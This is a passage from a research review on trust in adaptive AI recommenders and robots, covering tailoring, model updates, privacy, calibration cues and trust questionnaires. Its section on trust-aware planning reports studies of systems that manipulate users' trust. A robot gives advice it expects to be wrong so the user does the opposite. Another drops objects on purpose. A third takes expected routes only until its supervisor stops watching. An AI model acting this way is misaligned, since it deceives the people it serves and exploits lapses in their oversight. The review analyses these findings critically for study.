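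The results are consistent with tailoring causing a moderate loss of trust, but not much of a gain. The estimated change in competent trust was −0.20 points, with a standard error of 0.13, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.06. For emotional trust, the interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.17.

Yazan and colleagues measured reliance by whether people switched their decision after talking to the assistant. Of the 291 people who first approved the budget, 166 (57%) switched to rejecting it, while only 9.5% of those who first rejected it switched to approving it. Tailoring made no detectable difference. Among people who first approved the budget, 55% switched with a tailored assistant and 59% with a plain one. With groups of this size, the true difference (tailored minus plain) could be anywhere from about −15 to +8 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have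 missed a moderate effect.

Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion by the fall in confidence in the experts. They calculated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of warmth or tailoring on persuasion with a standardised coefficient of at least 0.20 in size, or an interaction between them of at least 0.24. These correspond to about 10 and 13 points on the confidence scale. The figures apply only to persuasion, so they can't be used to judge the results for trust and reliance.

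The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive on average. Adding either tailoring or warmth alone reduced its effect by nearly eight points (p = 0.025 and p = 0.022). Adding both reduced it by only 3.6 points, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.29). The coefficients for tailoring and warmth alone were each about −0.15, and the interaction was 0.20, all smaller than the study could reliably detect. Significant results for effects this small tend to overstate the true effect, so the exact pattern should be treated with caution until the study is replicated.

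Tailoring also made the answers easier to read and about 21 words longer, although the arguments were the same. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the extra comparisons may have diluted the arguments, since an analogy from gardening adds nothing to the case against a flood budget. When they adjusted for readability, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant, but their interaction still was. The adjustment can't show which change mattered, because tailoring and readability changed together.

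Tailoring did change people's choices in Rahman and colleagues' study, perhaps because their assistant also chose which arguments to stress. Yazan and colleagues cite another experiment consistent with this, in which people agreed more with the AI in two of three tasks when explanations matched their own criteria for the decision. A person who cares mainly about cost may respond to an argument about cost, with or without an analogy from her job.

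People who trusted the assistant's honesty more lost more confidence in the experts, while those with higher emotional trust lost less. People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly trusted the assistant less but were more likely to switch. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the second decision, so some participants may have adjusted their trust to fit that decision.

### Updates that break the user's picture

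Adaptation can also reduce trust, or make existing trust less useful. The best-studied problem arises because users are good at learning when a system tends to be wrong.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts whether patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a new version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps accepting its predictions for those patients when she should now check them.

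Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients. The old version was right about 950 of them and the new one is right about 980, with all 20 of its errors on elderly patients whom the old version got right. The score is still high, at 930/950 or about 0.98, even though all 20 errors fall where the doctor has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define *local* compatibility, which requires the new version to stay correct wherever the old one was correct and this particular user trusted it.

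They tested the effect of updates with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin, initially right 80% of the time, recommended an answer. Workers could accept it, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer, for a net gain of zero. To make money, they had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%.

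When the update introduced no new errors, the workers' scores improved. When it moved Marvin's errors to different objects, the workers did worse than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%. The updated group's scores settled again once they had learned the new pattern of errors.

The payments help explain why such a large improvement in accuracy helped so little. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn $2.40 over the last 75 rounds at 80% accuracy and $2.55 at 85%. The update could therefore earn her at most 15 cents more, while accepting a single wrong recommendation cost her 16. If the penalty for mistakes had been smaller, workers might have earned more with the update despite the disruption.

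Bansal and colleagues measured scores rather than asking workers how much they trusted Marvin. The experiment shows that team performance fell and that, at least for a while, workers were less able to tell Marvin's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. A worker could have kept trusting Marvin throughout and lost money because of it.

Ordinary retraining can produce many new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The larger training set improved performance every time, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. They propose adding a penalty to training:

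new loss = L + λ × D

Here L is the usual penalty for errors, D is the same penalty counted only on examples that the old version got right, and λ sets how much extra weight those examples receive. Increasing λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could reduce accuracy more.

When a recommender learns preferences, the direction of learning matters. In the search example, the recommender gives health a weight of 0.6 and the searcher gives it 0.8, so the advice is wrong for her when the chance of a threat is between 25% and 67%. If the recommender learns a weight of 0.75, it will advise using the robot when the chance is above 33%. Its advice will then be wrong only between 25% and 33%, where it was already wrong before.

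But suppose it overshoots to 0.9 and advises using the robot whenever the threat level is above 11%. If all threat levels are equally common, the share of advice that suits her rises from 58% to 86%, but the compatibility score is only 0.76 because the advice has become worse between 11% and 25%. She had learned to accept the advice in that range, and now it tells her to use the robot when she would rather save time. So in this task, learning disrupts what the user knows about when to accept advice only if the recommender overshoots or moves the wrong way. With more priorities to learn, an update could easily improve one and worsen another.

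### Whether users notice

An update can only lower trust directly if the user notices the change. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether people notice a change of model, with 252 people who used facial recognition to find matches for photographs from the American Civil War. Each person completed eight searches, and the software chose one of two models at random for each. After every search but the first, people said whether the model had changed.

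Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed only 49% of the time, even though the older model returned 378 results on average and the newer one 20. They said the model had changed in 57% of the cases where it had and 62% of the cases where it hadn't. Only one photograph came up twice in a person's eight searches, which probably made comparison harder. Shoppers have the same difficulty because they seldom ask for the same thing twice.

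People did rate the newer model as more accurate (34 against 18 on a scale from −100 to 100), so they could respond to better results without recognising a new model. But the newer model helped them only a little. When a search contained a correct match, they found it 63% of the time with the newer model and 56% with the older one, and the difference in false matches was not significant.

If users miss updates, unwarranted trust may be more common than lost trust. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures. A notice may therefore help with both problems, but only if it gives users some idea of what to check. The doctor would learn much more from "less reliable for patients over 70" than from "improved accuracy".

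Explanations can make a change in an AI easier to notice, which isn't always good for trust. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) ran experiments in which an AI's explanations changed halfway through, while its recommendations followed the same pattern for all participants. Participants judged either whether mushrooms were poisonous, which few people know much about, or whether borrowers would repay loans, which most people know something about.

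Participants noticed the new explanations in both tasks, but there was no reliable evidence that they followed the recommendations more or less often. In the loan task, their reported trust changed with how well the new explanations fitted what they already believed. This is better evidence of an effect on trust itself than the experiment with Marvin, because Wang and Yin asked about trust and kept the recommendations the same. It also shows that trust can change for a poor reason. If an updated model used a real but surprising pattern in loan repayments, an accurate explanation of that pattern could reduce trust.

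A system can also let users keep the old version. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo-identification site that a new model was available and let them switch between the two for two weeks. Across 100 photographs, they preferred the new model for 54, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. Seven of the ten generally favoured the new model. Even after two weeks, the participants had inconsistent theories about how the models worked. Some thought the old one was slower, though both took the same time. Letting users choose may therefore spare them an unwelcome change without giving them an accurate understanding of either version.

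### Discomfort about data

Personalisation needs information about the user, and collecting it may reduce trust even if the advice improves. This is probably because users doubt the provider's benevolence. A customer who discovers that a shop has inferred an illness from her purchases may accept that its recommendations are accurate but still wonder what else it will do with the information.

Nilashi and colleagues note that earlier research had studied perceived privacy and security as influences on trust in online shops. These concerns could plausibly affect trust in recommenders too, but trusting a shop with payment details is different from trusting its advice, and a customer might lose one kind of trust without losing the other.

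In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues told participants in the tailored groups that the assistant would use their occupation, field of study and hobbies, and it mentioned this information openly in its answers. Trust did not fall detectably, although the confidence intervals include a loss of nearly half a point. This was a mild test, because participants had volunteered these facts a few minutes earlier for a study with no personal stakes. They had much less reason to object than a customer whose purchases a shop had been tracking.

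A better test would give everyone the same recommendations and vary only where people thought the information behind them came from. If people trusted the recommendations less when they believed the information came from their browsing history rather than their own answers, the way it was collected would explain the difference.

Explanations could help here, since transparency was the only factor that affected belief in benevolence and integrity in Wang and Benbasat's experiment. But they could also make matters worse, because an explanation like "Recommended because you searched for knee pain" shows customers that the agent is monitoring their searches. Asking customers directly, or letting them delete what the agent has inferred, seems less likely to surprise them, though it takes them more effort and leaves the agent with less to learn from.

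### Suspicion of a sales pitch

People may also discount a message if they think it is meant to persuade them. If so, an assistant that mentions a user's profession while arguing against the experts could seem to be using that detail as a sales tactic. Yazan and colleagues suggest that tailoring and praise may have signalled an intent to persuade, which may have made the assistant seem less accurate.

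They didn't measure whether participants suspected such an intent, but their trust questions come fairly close. On the scale they call competent trust, participants rated whether the assistant was honest, had integrity and provided unbiased information, which is mostly what Benbasat and Wang call integrity. The plain, neutral assistant got the highest ratings, as we would expect if participants were suspicious, but the differences were not significant.

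Suspicion explains the persuasion results less well. An assistant that combines tailoring with greetings, praise and emojis ought to look most like a sales pitch, yet it was nearly as persuasive as the plain, neutral one. Another explanation, from Yazan and colleagues, is that personal references suit a warm assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one. If so, tailoring failed in the neutral version mainly because it seemed odd rather than suspicious.

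Several of Sun and Wang's participants became sceptical of an assistant that both praised them and took their side, which is some evidence of suspicion. However, the assistant had changed its position as well as its wording, and the scepticism appeared in comments rather than as a measured fall in trust. It is plausible that tailored wording alone reduces trust by making users suspicious, but this study does not show it.

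An explanation may not remove suspicion if it is itself part of the sales pitch. Its effect may depend on how good the advice is. In *It seems smart but it acts stupid* (2023), people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with AI advice. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust, but they raised trust in the more accurate model. This result is more useful than a general increase would be, because it suggests that an explanation's style does not always win trust for poor advice. An assistant could also let users ask for an argument without its personal references, so they can see what remains.

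### Loss of control

A recommender that infers what a user wants may leave her with less say over her choices. If a film service infers that she likes thrillers and stops showing her comedies, she may not be able to correct it, or even know that she needs to. Wang and Benbasat found that customers who felt restricted by an agent believed less in its competence, but no less in its benevolence or integrity. They seem to have seen the restriction as poor design rather than bad faith. This is fairly direct evidence that restriction can harm one part of trust, though it concerns how people could choose products, not whether they could control what the agent learned about them.

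Mohanty and colleagues describe a similar complaint about Spotify, whose 2019 update removed features and gave users less control over how they organised their music. This frustrated many users, but frustration is not the same as distrust, since a listener might resent the service's menus and still accept its song recommendations.

Earlier research that Mohanty and colleagues cite found that giving users some control can raise their trust, but the effect depends on the kind of control. Wang and Yin cite a study by Honeycutt and colleagues in which giving feedback to improve a model could lower people's trust in it, possibly because correcting a system draws attention to its mistakes. If so, the lower trust might be better calibrated, and removing the feedback button to protect trust would be a mistake. Wang and Yin also describe research which found that users may have a worse experience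 and lose trust if the amount of detail requested in their feedback doesn't match the explanations they receive.

In the search task, the simplest control would be a slider for the weight the recommender gives to health. The searcher could correct the recommender's wrong guess directly instead of rejecting its advice at one building after another, and she could lock the weight once it suited her. But she would also have to notice when her priorities had changed, which is part of what an adaptive recommender was supposed to do for her.

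## Recommenders that plan around the user's trust

A recommender that can predict a user's trust can also take that trust into account when planning its advice. In Bhat and colleagues' model, a recommender advises a person who is searching buildings. The value of the trust that results from a piece of advice can outweigh the advice's expected reward at the current building, even when the recommender and the searcher have exactly the same priorities.

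Suppose both put a weight of 0.8 on health, and two buildings remain, with threat levels of 30% and 90%. With those weights, she should send the robot into both buildings. Her trust is 0.6 (α = 60, β = 40), a success adds 20 to α, and a failure adds 50 to β. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume she picks at random whenever she ignores the advice, and both buildings count equally.

| Advice at the first building | Send the robot | Go in without it |
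|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at the first building | 2.08 | 2.32 |
| Expected trust afterwards | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Expected loss at the second building | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Total expected loss | 5.43 | 5.39 |

Sending the robot is the better choice at the first building, but there is a 70% chance that the building is empty, which would make the advice look like a waste of time. The recommender therefore does slightly better overall by giving the worse advice there, because this keeps more of her trust for the building where she most needs to follow its advice. This behaviour follows from maximising the total reward, so no designer has to write a rule for it.

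### When distrust is useful

In that example the recommender protects the searcher's trust, but *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* shows that the same kind of planning can also lower trust. In its simulated mission, a person and a robot search 15 sites. The robot scans each site and advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear, while the person has only a rougher advance report of the danger. The combined penalty for injury and delay at a site with a threat is 110 without the gear and 61 with it. At an empty site, it is 6 without the gear and 50 with it. The gear is therefore worth wearing when the chance of a threat is above about 47%.

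Under the reverse-psychology rule, a person whose trust is 0.2 does the opposite of what the robot advises 80% of the time, so advising her against the gear will usually get her to wear it. Trust of 0.2 thus gives the robot as much influence over her as trust of 0.8. At 0.5, the robot's advice makes no difference to what she does.

Trust can fall from that level faster than it can rise, because in this simulation a failure adds 20 to β and a success adds only 10 to α. If α and β both start at 50, one success raises trust to 0.55 and one failure lowers it to 0.42. Once trust is low, the robot keeps recommending the opposite of what it is trying to get her to do. Most of this advice turns out to be wrong, so her trust falls further. Her distrust is then fully justified, so the team would score well on a measure of calibration alone.

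This incentive disappears if the robot assumes the disuse rule, because a distrustful user then ignores the advice instead of doing the opposite. But this holds only if the robot treats its own scan as the truth. When Guo, Shi and Yang had the planner treat the advance report as the truth instead, the planner assigned a higher value to low trust, because the team would do better if the person ignored the robot.

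### A reward for gaining trust

Guo, Shi and Yang's remedy is to pay the robot a bonus whenever its advice gains trust:

new reward = R + λ × G

Here R is the mission reward, and G is 1 if the advice gains trust and 0 if it doesn't. The weight λ is 80 / (1 + exp(0.5k)) at site k, so it falls from about 30 at the first site to 0.04 at the last. Gaining trust therefore adds a lot to the robot's total reward at early sites, but the mission reward matters more later.

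The table gives averages over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate scanner. Each cell shows the team's reward (less negative is better), followed by the user's final trust.

| Initial trust | Rule the robot assumes | Rule the user follows | Mission reward only | With trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768, 0.22 | −833, 0.35 |
| 0.33 | Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809, 0.22 | −763, 0.35 |
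| 0.33 | Disuse | Disuse | −711, 0.48 | −713, 0.48 |
| 0.67 | Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −798, 0.60 | −801, 0.63 |
| 0.67 | Reverse psychology | Disuse | −716, 0.60 | −698, 0.63 |
| 0.67 | Disuse | Disuse | −700, 0.63 | −700, 0.63 |

When a distrustful user did the opposite of what the robot advised, the bonus stopped trust from collapsing but lowered the team's score by 65 points, and trust ended barely above where it began. When she only ignored the advice, the bonus raised the team's score by 46 points, because without it the robot had been giving bad advice to someone who wasn't going to reverse it. The robot did better still when it assumed the right rule from the start. The simulation had no human participants, so it can't show how often people treat a robot's advice this way, although Guo, Shi and Yang cite research that found reverse psychology between people.

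According to Benk and Sokol, the usual standard in automation research is that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. The bonus rewards warranted trust to the extent that, in the simulation, the robot's advice gains trust only if it matches what is at the site.

But advice that matches the threat does not always suit the user. The bonus favours advising against the gear whenever the chance of a threat is below 50%, even for someone who would want the gear at a 20% risk. This hardly matters in the simulation, where the mission reward's threshold for recommending the gear is 47%, but it would matter for a cautious searcher. The bonus also rewards any gain in trust, however much the user already trusts the robot. Overtrust is unlikely in this model because failures count twice as much as successes, which tends to keep predicted trust below the robot's success rate.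 If designers instead based the bonus on higher trust ratings, a chat assistant could increase it by agreeing with its users.

The bonus also fades too early to remove the incentive completely. At the last site, the robot still gives a distrustful user the advice it expects to be worse, so that she will do the opposite. A rule against giving such advice would prevent this directly, but it would also rule out the small sacrifice in the two-building example.

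### Easy tasks first

Trust-aware planning can also help people who underestimate a capable robot. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm that clears a table of three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. As the robot reaches for each object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object herself. The team earns 1 point for each bottle the robot clears, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass, and nothing if she steps in. If the robot drops an object, the team loses no points for a bottle, 4 for the can and 9 for the glass.

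The robot can't observe the person's trust, so it infers trust from whether the person steps in. Its planner started with the bottles, which even a wary person will usually let the robot move, and left the glass until last. A second robot, which planned without considering trust, moved the glass first because it was worth the most.

Chen and colleagues tested both robots with 201 people online, who watched videos, and 20 who worked with a real arm. With the robot that planned around trust, people stepped in to save the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in person. Teams also earned significantly more points in both settings. Average trust changed in much the same way with both robots, so the advantage seems to have come from attempting the risky object after trust had grown. The robot never dropped anything in these experiments, so people were right to trust it more.

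Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that had a 90% chance of dropping the glass and could also fail on purpose. It reached for the can first to test the person's trust. If she let it continue, the robot inferred that her trust was high and deliberately dropped the bottles to make her more likely to take the glass herself.

Letting the robot take the glass loses 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8). Dropping all three bottles gives up only 0.9 points, because Chen and colleagues had cut the reward for each bottle to 0.3 points in this simulation. Dropping them is therefore worthwhile if it makes her at least 12 percentage points more likely to step in. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, it would have to make her 38 percentage points more likely to do so.

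The robot that failed deliberately scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust. Within the model, this is good evidence that the highest trust is not always best for the team. Chen and colleagues describe the robot as calibrating trust to its abilities, but the model represents trust as a single number, so the person gets a more accurate view of how the robot handles glasses by forming a false view of how it handles bottles. The robot arm couldn't speak, but a recommender that communicates in words could tell the user which of its recommendations are unreliable.

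### Worse plans while trust is low

*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2021) describes a robot that earns trust by doing what its supervisor expects. The supervisor has a different map from the robot, so the robot's shortest route may look wrong to her, and she may stop it. While her trust is low, the planner chooses a longer route that she would expect. Once her trust is high and she is less likely to be watching, it switches to the shortest route.

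In the model, an expected route always raises the user's trust, up to a maximum. A surprising route also raises trust if the user isn't watching and learns only that the robot reached its goal, but it can lower trust if the user is watching. The experiment confirmed that people watch less as trust grows. The chance of watching, estimated from participants' choices, fell from 72% at the lowest of four trust levels to 23% at the highest.

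In the experiment, 79 people each supervised a robot for ten rounds. Final trust averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware planner, 0.55 with a robot that chose between the two kinds of route at random, and 0.39 with one that always took the shortest route. The planner's total cost averaged 156, versus 3,170 for a robot that always took the expected route.

Most of that difference in cost probably comes from one task, in which the expected route cost 500 and the shortest 19. In the other three tasks, the expected routes cost between 8 and 17 and the shortest between 6 and 8. Participants got the high-cost task only at the highest trust level, where the planner had already stopped taking expected routes. So the experiment shows that the strategy can work, but the size of the saving is a poor guide to how much it would save elsewhere.

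This robot earns trust by taking expected routes, then uses it to take surprising ones. That does no harm if its map is correct, as Zahedi and Sreedharan assume. They acknowledge that a robot with an uncertain map should heavily penalize failures while nobody is watching, so that it doesn't build more trust than it deserves. The same strategy would be worrying in a shopping recommender that suggested good bargains until a customer stopped checking prices.

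### Changing the explanation or the pace

Designers can also keep the recommendation the same and change what comes with it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

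Participants relied on the AI more when they trusted it more. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the assistant respond to trust ratings below 5 or above 8. The table shows the effects of these responses on problems where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

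| Trust rating | What the assistant adds | Effect compared with adding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | An explanation supporting its answer | 13–31% less under-reliance, 10–19% better accuracy |
| Above 8 | Reasons its answer might be wrong | 10–23% less over-reliance, 8–20% better accuracy |
| Below 5 | A ten-second message that the AI is thinking | No clear benefit |
| Above 8 | A ten-second pause before the final choice | Less inappropriate reliance, better accuracy |

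Giving explanations every time worked less well, and always giving supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate overall. Adapting to trust also helped when the assistant was a real language model, Llama 3.1, instead of a simulated one. When trust was low or high, accuracy on the science questions was 67.8% with adaptation and 58.4% without it.

These results are promising, but each group had only 20 or 30 people. Participants who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of the benefit may have come from the wait. The results for the thinking message don't show whether it did, because that delay came before the advice rather than after it. The message was also untrue, since the AI did no extra reasoning. An early explanation can change later trust ratings, so the low-trust moments in one group may not be fully comparable with those in another.

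The thresholds respond to extreme trust, which isn't necessarily miscalibrated. A doctor who gives a trust rating of 9 to an AI that is right 95% of the time would still get arguments against its advice. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this problem. It was probably minor in their experiments, where the simulated AI was right only 64% or 71% of the time.

Outside an experiment, few people would rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of predicting the ratings from the record of each interaction, which included the AI's recent accuracy. The best predictions had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust. No method scored above 0.5 at detecting low or high trust, on a measure where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. An assistant that used these predictions would often intervene at the wrong moment.

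### Responding to reliance

A system can respond to what people do instead of guessing how much they trust it. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), 116 people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone whose automatic inspection could become less reliable in some weather. When people's reliance suggested poor calibration, the system showed a cue that prompted them to reconsider. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) reports that such cues improved trust and team performance. It also describes Pred-RC, a method that decides when to show information about the machine's confidence by predicting people's reliance with and without it. Showing this information selectively spares people from having to monitor it constantly.

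Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tested directly for over-reliance by giving people some deliberately wrong advice as they solved logic puzzles about medicines for alien patients under time pressure. In a first experiment with 147 people, responses to two questions with wrong advice were enough to sort participants into high and low over-reliers with 92% accuracy. Response times and personality questions added nothing useful.

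A second experiment, with 526 people, adapted the timing of advice after two probes. High over-reliers saw the advice before answering if the AI was certain, and got no advice if it was uncertain. Low over-reliers usually saw the advice first, but when a question was easy and the AI was certain, they had to answer on their own before seeing it. The table compares this personalised policy with giving each group the other group's policy, and with always showing advice first. Accuracy is the participant's score minus the AI's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

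| | Personalised | Other group's policy | Advice always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| High over-reliers: accuracy | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Low over-reliers: accuracy | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Low over-reliers: seconds per question | 50.6 | 39.8 | 43.5 |

Personalisation made high over-reliers significantly more accurate. It slowed low over-reliers down without detectably changing their accuracy. Accuracy across all participants didn't improve significantly (p = 0.11).

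The benefit to high over-reliers also depends on the AI being uncertain exactly when its recommendation is wrong. This was true in the experiment, so their policy removed every wrong recommendation and kept all the others, but few real systems have uncertainty estimates that accurate. The results also suggest that personalisation may have been unnecessary. Low over-reliers were about as accurate with the high over-reliers' policy as with their own, and they were faster and more likely to find the AI helpful. A fixed policy of withholding uncertain advice from everyone might therefore have worked at least as well. Like the informed prior in Bhat and Shi's experiment, a well-chosen fixed strategy can leave little for adaptation to improve.

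Each probe question exposes the user to bad advice. This is harmless when the task involves imaginary aliens, but a clinic would have to correct the advice before anyone acted on it.

### Estimating the gap

Correcting trust properly requires estimating both how much the user trusts the recommender and how much trust it deserves. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) focuses on the second, case by case. Its method uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which choice gives the highest reward in which circumstances. The algorithm takes the facts of a case and the opinions of both the person and the AI, estimates the best answer, and marks each opinion as one to trust or not. On data from three earlier sets of decisions, following these marks would have produced 10 to 38% more reward than people's actual decisions did. No live users saw the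 marks, so the figures assume that people would trust and follow them.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates both sides during a conversation:

gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

If the user's estimated trust exceeds the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness by more than a set threshold, the chatbot treats her as trusting too much, displays a warning and adjusts the instructions to its language model. If her estimated trust is far below its estimated trustworthiness, it responds to too little trust. This is closer to Lee and See's definition of calibration than a threshold on trust alone, but it depends on the accuracy of both estimates. The trust estimate gives about 85% of the weight to whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers and 15% to what she reports, so someone who accepts an answer because she is in a hurry will look more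 trusting than she is. The trustworthiness estimate depends on an observer's judgements during the conversation.

Ding and colleagues tested the system in 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, mainly to find faults in the design. The system's initial estimate of trustworthiness came from a general benchmark score that might have little to do with the task, and stricter thresholds for riskier situations didn't make it respond more readily to risk. Its policy for users who trusted too much was to offer an explanation, but correcting the answer was what narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases they observed. Six cases are very few, and the system itself estimated both trust and trustworthiness. But a correction has an advantage over an explanation or a warning because it can narrow the gap by improving the advice.

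## Measuring trust by asking

Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant could only work as well as the trust ratings it responded to. Trust is an attitude, and researchers mostly measure it by asking people. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Alsaid, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring trust*, compared the wording of 46 trust questionnaires containing 626 items in total.

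### What the questionnaires ask

| Questionnaire | Typical questions, paraphrased | What it mainly captures |
|---|---|---|
| Muir's questionnaire | Can you predict what the system will do next? Can you count on it to do its job? Will it cope with situations it hasn't met yet? | Trust based on performance |
| Jian scale (12 statements) | Is the system deceptive? Are you wary of it? Is it dependable? Does it have integrity? | General trust and distrust |
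| Short Jian scale (3 statements) | Are you confident in it? Is it reliable? Can you trust it? | General trust, with an emphasis on performance |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (20 words) | How competent, consistent, sincere or kind is it? | Beliefs about trustworthiness |
| Intention to rely | Would you follow its recommendation? Would you want to? | Willingness to act on advice |

*Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* reproduces a four-question version of Muir's questionnaire, with one question about predictability. If a recommender begins to adapt, a user might give it one point more for doing its job and one point more for overall trust, but two points less for predictability. Her average score would stay the same, although her view of the recommender had changed a good deal. The nine-question version that Bhat and Shi used could hide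 a change in the same way.

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, built their scale from words that people associate with trust. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of the methods in use, the scale became the most popular self-report measure in the field. However, expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on robots, point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words but published a scale made of statements, without reporting how they derived the statements from the words.

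The scale seems to work reasonably well anyway. In one test in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), people imagined going back to an AI assistant that had helped them choose a phone plan. Some read that it had ranked the plans by quality, and others read that it had put paying companies' plans first without saying so. Trust averaged 5.09 out of 7 in the first group and 2.83 in the second. But the second group had just read about the sponsorship, and a customer who never found out would have no reason to give a lower score.

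McGrath and colleagues also chose three of the 12 statements as a short form for studies that measure trust repeatedly. None of the three mentions integrity, yet the short form also detected the effect of the hidden sponsorship (5.30 against 2.92). Its Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to different items agree, was 0.97. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, Razin and Feigh (2023) advise keeping alpha below 0.95 because higher values suggest redundancy. With three items, an alpha of 0.97 means that the answers correlate with one another at about 0.92, so the items ask nearly the same question.

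With the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), users report what they believe about the recommender. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes it as a measure of perceived trustworthiness, so in Lee and See's terms it captures the beliefs that shape trust more than trust itself. The current version has two performance scales (reliable and competent) and three moral ones (ethical, transparent and benevolent), which makes it useful for separating reactions to better advice from reactions to a friendlier assistant.

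People seem to distinguish these qualities in principle. When 92 people sorted 41 trust-related words into groups of their own, 74% made at least four groups, and the most common labels they gave the groups matched the five scales. But when people rate a particular robot or person, the scales often correlate above 0.5, and statistical analyses usually find only the two broad factors. Even so, in Ullman's doctoral dissertation, news about an agent's kindness changed its benevolence score more than its other scores. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) notes that much of the information about how the scale was developed is in that dissertation.

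Users can also mark an MDMT item as "Does Not Fit" if it doesn't apply to the system, such as kindness for a threat detector. Ullman and Malle (2019) treat these answers as missing in *MDMT*, the instructions for the first version. This could distort a comparison between a chatty adaptive assistant and a plain fixed one. If many users think that moral words don't apply to the plain one, its moral score will come only from those who think they do.

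Intention to rely on a system is closer to behaviour than trust is. Bhat and colleagues measured it with six of the ten items from Lyons and Guznov's scale. McGrath and colleagues asked whether people expected to follow the system's recommendation, would follow it and would like to. In their studies, trust scores predicted these intentions very well, even after allowing for how trustworthy the story had made the system look. Some of that agreement is probably because people answered similar questions about the same short story one after another. The two measures aren't interchangeable, since in Bhat and Shi's experiment with a good prior, intentions differed between recommenders but trust did not.

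### One slider after every building

The slider ratings that Bhat and colleagues collected after every building can be summarized as average trust, the mean of all the ratings, or final trust, the last rating. A questionnaire after the mission gives a retrospective measure, for which the user has to sum up the whole experience. These three measures can differ widely, as in the example of two invented searchers.

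| After building | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Ben | 75 | 70 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20 |

Ana's recommender started badly and then learned her priorities, while Ben's had a lucky start. Their average trust is the same, but Ana would probably begin another mission willing to listen to the recommender, and Ben would not. Ana's early doubts lower her average, although they were justified at the time. Final trust excludes those doubts, but it depends on one answer, which bad luck at the last building could lower.

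A retrospective questionnaire score can't replace either the final or the average slider rating. In Bhat and Shi's data, the questionnaire score for the non-learner was close to its final rating in one experiment and close to its average rating in the other. For an adaptive recommender, it makes most sense to report the whole series of ratings, because the question is whether trust changes as the advice improves.

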